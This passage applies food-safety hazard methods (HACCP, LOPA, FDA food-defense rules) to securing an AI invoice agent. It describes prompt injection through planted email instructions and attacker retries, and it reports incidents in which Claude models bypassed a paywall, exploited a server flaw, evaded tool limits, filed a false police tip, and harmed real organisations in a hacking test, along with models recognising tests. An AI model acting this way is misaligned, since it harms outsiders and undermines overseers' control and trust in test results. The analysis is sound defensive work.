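A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. For example, the notes field of an invoice might contain an instruction for any software reading it to send a list of suppliers to a certain address. Incidents in which coding agents obeyed such instructions were the largest class in the collection of 199 agent incidents. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large-scale attack on the agent system OpenClaw, in which planted instructions led agents to reveal their users' private information.

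An average failure rate can be badly misleading when the hazard reacts to the check. Suppose a company tests its agent with ten kinds of false email, and the agent accepts 2% of the emails of each of nine kinds and 80% of the tenth. The average is about 10%, which would be the right figure if the hazard turned up at random. But a thief who discovers the tenth kind will send only that kind, and the failure rate will rise to 80%.

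Attackers can also try again. If an agent obeys a planted instruction once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts. A published success rate for prompt injection is of little use unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker could learn from the failures.

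The LOPA estimate for the invoice agent has this weakness, because it assumed that the agent accepts only one false request in five. If thieves find a form of email that the agent always accepts, the latest estimate, 0.04 losses a year with both confirmations and the bank's name check, becomes

20 × 0.035 × 0.3 = 0.21 per year

or about one loss every five years, when the company tolerates one in 20. It would be safer to give the agent's own judgement no credit in the table, and to treat any fraud it does spot as a bonus.

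Wang and colleagues list defences at three levels: filters on the model's inputs, audits of its outputs, and constraints on what the agent can do while it runs. Filters and audits have to recognise an attack, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through. Constraints on the agent's actions work even if nobody notices the attack.

### How food law treats a deliberate attacker

Food companies have the same problem when somebody wants to poison the food. A HACCP team relies largely on experience to judge how likely a hazard is, but almost no plant has ever had a poisoner. A team that relied only on its own plant's history would therefore not identify poisoning as a hazard to control.

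In 2016 the FDA issued a separate rule for this, 21 CFR Part 121, which Federal Register's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) summarises. Larger companies have had to comply since July 2019, according to a chart from the FDA (2016). Each facility must examine every point, step and procedure in its process. The current text, in eCFR's *Food Defense Measures*, requires it to consider at least three things:

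- how severe and widespread the harm to public health would be if someone added a contaminant there;
- how much physical access a person has to the product;
- how able an attacker would be to contaminate it successfully.

The criteria do not include how often anyone has attacked such a step before. A step is an "actionable process step" if it has a significant vulnerability and a countermeasure there is both possible and essential. This definition closely follows that of a critical control point, with an attacker in place of a hazard. FDA guidance lists four types of activity that usually qualify: receiving or loading bulk liquids, storing and handling liquids, handling secondary ingredients, and mixing. In all four, a small amount of poison could spread through many servings.

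The assessment must also consider an inside attacker. Christopher Snabes of The Acheson Group, a consultancy, writes in *Defensive Strategies* (Quality Assurance Magazine) that earlier rules relied on fences, locks and identity checks, while this one is based on the assumption that somebody is already inside, perhaps a trusted employee or contractor. An AI agent is also inside, because it holds valid credentials and uses them all day.

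For each actionable step, the facility chooses a countermeasure and explains in writing why it is sufficient. It then monitors the countermeasure, corrects failures and verifies that it works, much as in HACCP. But the rule contains no critical limits and does not require validation by scientific evidence, probably because nobody can run a trial with real poisoners. The written explanation replaces such a trial but is weaker evidence. Deliberate mass poisoning is also so rare that a plant would likely have a clean record with or without the rule.

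Two other requirements would suit agents. The facility must explain in writing why each step it did not select is safe to leave, which gives a reviewer something to challenge. It must also redo the analysis at least every three years, and whenever it learns of a new vulnerability, even if nothing in the plant has changed. For a company with an agent, news of a new kind of prompt injection would trigger a new analysis.

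### The rule applied to the agent's inbox

In the HACCP plan for the invoice agent, reading the email is not a critical control point, because a later step controls each hazard that could enter there. The criteria in Part 121 lead to a different answer for that step.

| Criterion | Reading the invoice email (step 1) |
|---|---|
| Harm if someone adds a contaminant | A planted instruction can misuse any permission the agent holds, not only those for paying invoices |
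| Access | Anyone who knows the address for invoices can put text in front of the agent |
| Attacker's ability to succeed | The agent has to read the message to do its job, and the sender can try as often as they like |
| Inside attacker | An employee can forward a doctored invoice from a trusted address |

Step 1 is therefore an actionable process step. The two methods give different results because the team applied the decision tree to one listed hazard at a time, and a planted instruction can cause harm that is not on the list. The phone call and the release rule would still stop a false account or a wrong amount, but they would not detect the agent deleting a competitor's invoice.

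One countermeasure is to split the job. A model with no tools reads the email and returns five fields: the payee, invoice number, order number, amount and account number. Ordinary software rejects anything else, and the agent with the tools never sees the email. The written explanation for this design could be short, because a planted instruction can reach only a model that cannot act. The worst that model can do is return false values, which the later checks already treat as untrustworthy.

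The drawback is that the agent loses everything in the email that doesn't fit a field, such as a request to pay half now and half on delivery. If 8% of the 12,000 emails contain something like this, and a person spends two minutes on each of those, the company pays for 32 hours of work a year.

### Agents that work around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how agents reacted to restrictions when nobody was attacking them. During tests and internal work, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used outside web services to get around limits in their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic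 judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that the model could not complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported an example later that month in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. The event was less serious than that headline sounds, since Claude obtained a token for a dashboard whose data is normally for sale, and the data consisted of total vote counts, not voters' registration records (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*).

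A restriction like this works on most people because they understand that a price is a condition they have to meet. An agent pursuing a goal may treat the price as one more obstacle, like a slow server, so the invoice plan doesn't allow the agent to edit purchase orders.

The best-known case in the report happened because whoever wrote the model's instructions had missed a hazard, not because the model worked around a restriction. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. On 18 July the model filled it in, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited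 logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". By luck, their system had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it. Because Anthropic had no working check on form submissions, it had to doubt every run since July in which a model could reach the internet, much as a beef plant has to hold everything made since its last good reading.

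The company is still reviewing those runs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a frequency from these cases for a LOPA table.

### Removing the capability

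Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In HACCP terms, this is redesign, which Codex calls for when no step can control a significant hazard.

It is unclear which checkpoint would have been enough. Software that let the model read pages but not send anything would have stopped the false tip, but perhaps not the Georgia query, where the unauthorised act was to obtain data. A list of approved websites would have stopped both, but it would have defeated the purpose of the test that produced the tip, which used randomly chosen pages. A person could have approved each submission, but repeated approvals cause fatigue.

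According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases. Even if the tooling blocked 50 out of 50, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar cases, and the next case may not be similar. Keeping the access off until there is better evidence seems right.

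The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same change after a worse incident. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time and no longer is. The figure should not be used in planning for an office agent, because that agent has not been asked to attack anything.

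Disconnecting evaluations from the internet protects outsiders but makes the tests worse. Anthropic had left the internet on in some evaluations to grade Claude on real tasks, and a simulated website is a poorer substitute. Disconnecting the evaluations also doesn't affect customers' agents, which still have browsers.

A less drastic measure is to end the task when a check blocks something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because, unlike a bacterium that survives cooking, an agent that receives only a refusal can try something else.

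Ending the run after every block would also stop some harmless runs. The earlier version of Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would give a run of 30 such actions an 11% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.996^30). For the invoice agent, it would make more sense to end the run only when an exact rule blocks a call or when the agent tries to use something outside its permissions.

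### When the agent recognises a test

Some models show awareness of being evaluated, so their behaviour in trials may not predict how they behave in ordinary use. The Peanut Corporation's auditor had the same problem because the company knew when to expect the visit.

An agent that can recognise tests weakens the statistics for validation. A company that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can normally claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the agent recognised 90% of the trials as tests, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary runs, and the company can only claim a rate below one in 100. If the agent recognised them all, the trials put no limit on the failure rate in use. The company usually won't know how many the agent recognised.

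A model's belief that it is being tested does not explain every failure. After earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, continued attacking, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. One edited transcript is weak evidence about other tasks, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

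A company can get better evidence by reviewing logs of ordinary runs, as Anthropic is now doing with its own internal use of Claude, and by testing the check instead of the agent. For example, an employee can submit a payment that the release rule should block. No model takes part in that test, so a model's behavior can't affect the result.

### Protections that do not need the agent's cooperation

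An instruction in a prompt works only if the agent follows it, and a classifier works only if it detects the problem. Some protections work even when the agent ignores its instructions and the problem goes undetected. The table applies these to the invoice agent, with assumed costs.

| Protection | For the invoice agent | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | The agent can propose new bank details, but only the employee who phoned the supplier can enter them | Two minutes for each of 200 changes, or about seven hours a year |
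| Limit enforced outside the agent | The payment system blocks anything more than 1% above the order | 600 blocked payments and 50 hours of review a year |
| Reversible action | The first payment to a new account is at most $1,000, and the rest waits for 30 days | Suppliers who change banks wait a month for most of their money |

Withholding the permission here takes roughly seven hours a year, which at $50 an hour costs about $330, less than 2% of one stolen payment of $18,400. The employee is already on the phone with the account number, so having the agent type it in saves little. Many permissions, like this one, are probably granted because it was easy and not because the task needed them.

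The delayed payment limits the damage when everything else has failed. If a thief has deceived the agent and both callers, the real supplier still hasn't received its money and will probably complain within 30 days. At 0.21 frauds a year, the expected loss falls from about $3,900 to about $200. The company has to weigh that saving against annoying 200 honest suppliers, and it might reasonably delay payment only on large invoices.

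These protections can also fail. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find boundaries that people had set up wrongly and models had exploited. Someone has to test each limit, including after a change that seems unrelated. None of the three protections stops a dishonest employee who is authorised to enter bank details, which is why Part 121 requires companies to consider dishonest insiders.

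Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more when its task requires more freedom. An invoice agent loses little without the power to change bank details, but an agent that researches suppliers on the open web is nearly useless without web access. Its owner can still withhold passwords, payment cards and the ability to submit forms, and can run it on a machine that holds no confidential files. The agent could then read almost anything, while an attacker who planted an instruction in a web page would have little to steal and few ways to make the agent act. Staff would have to place the orders and fill in the forms themselves.
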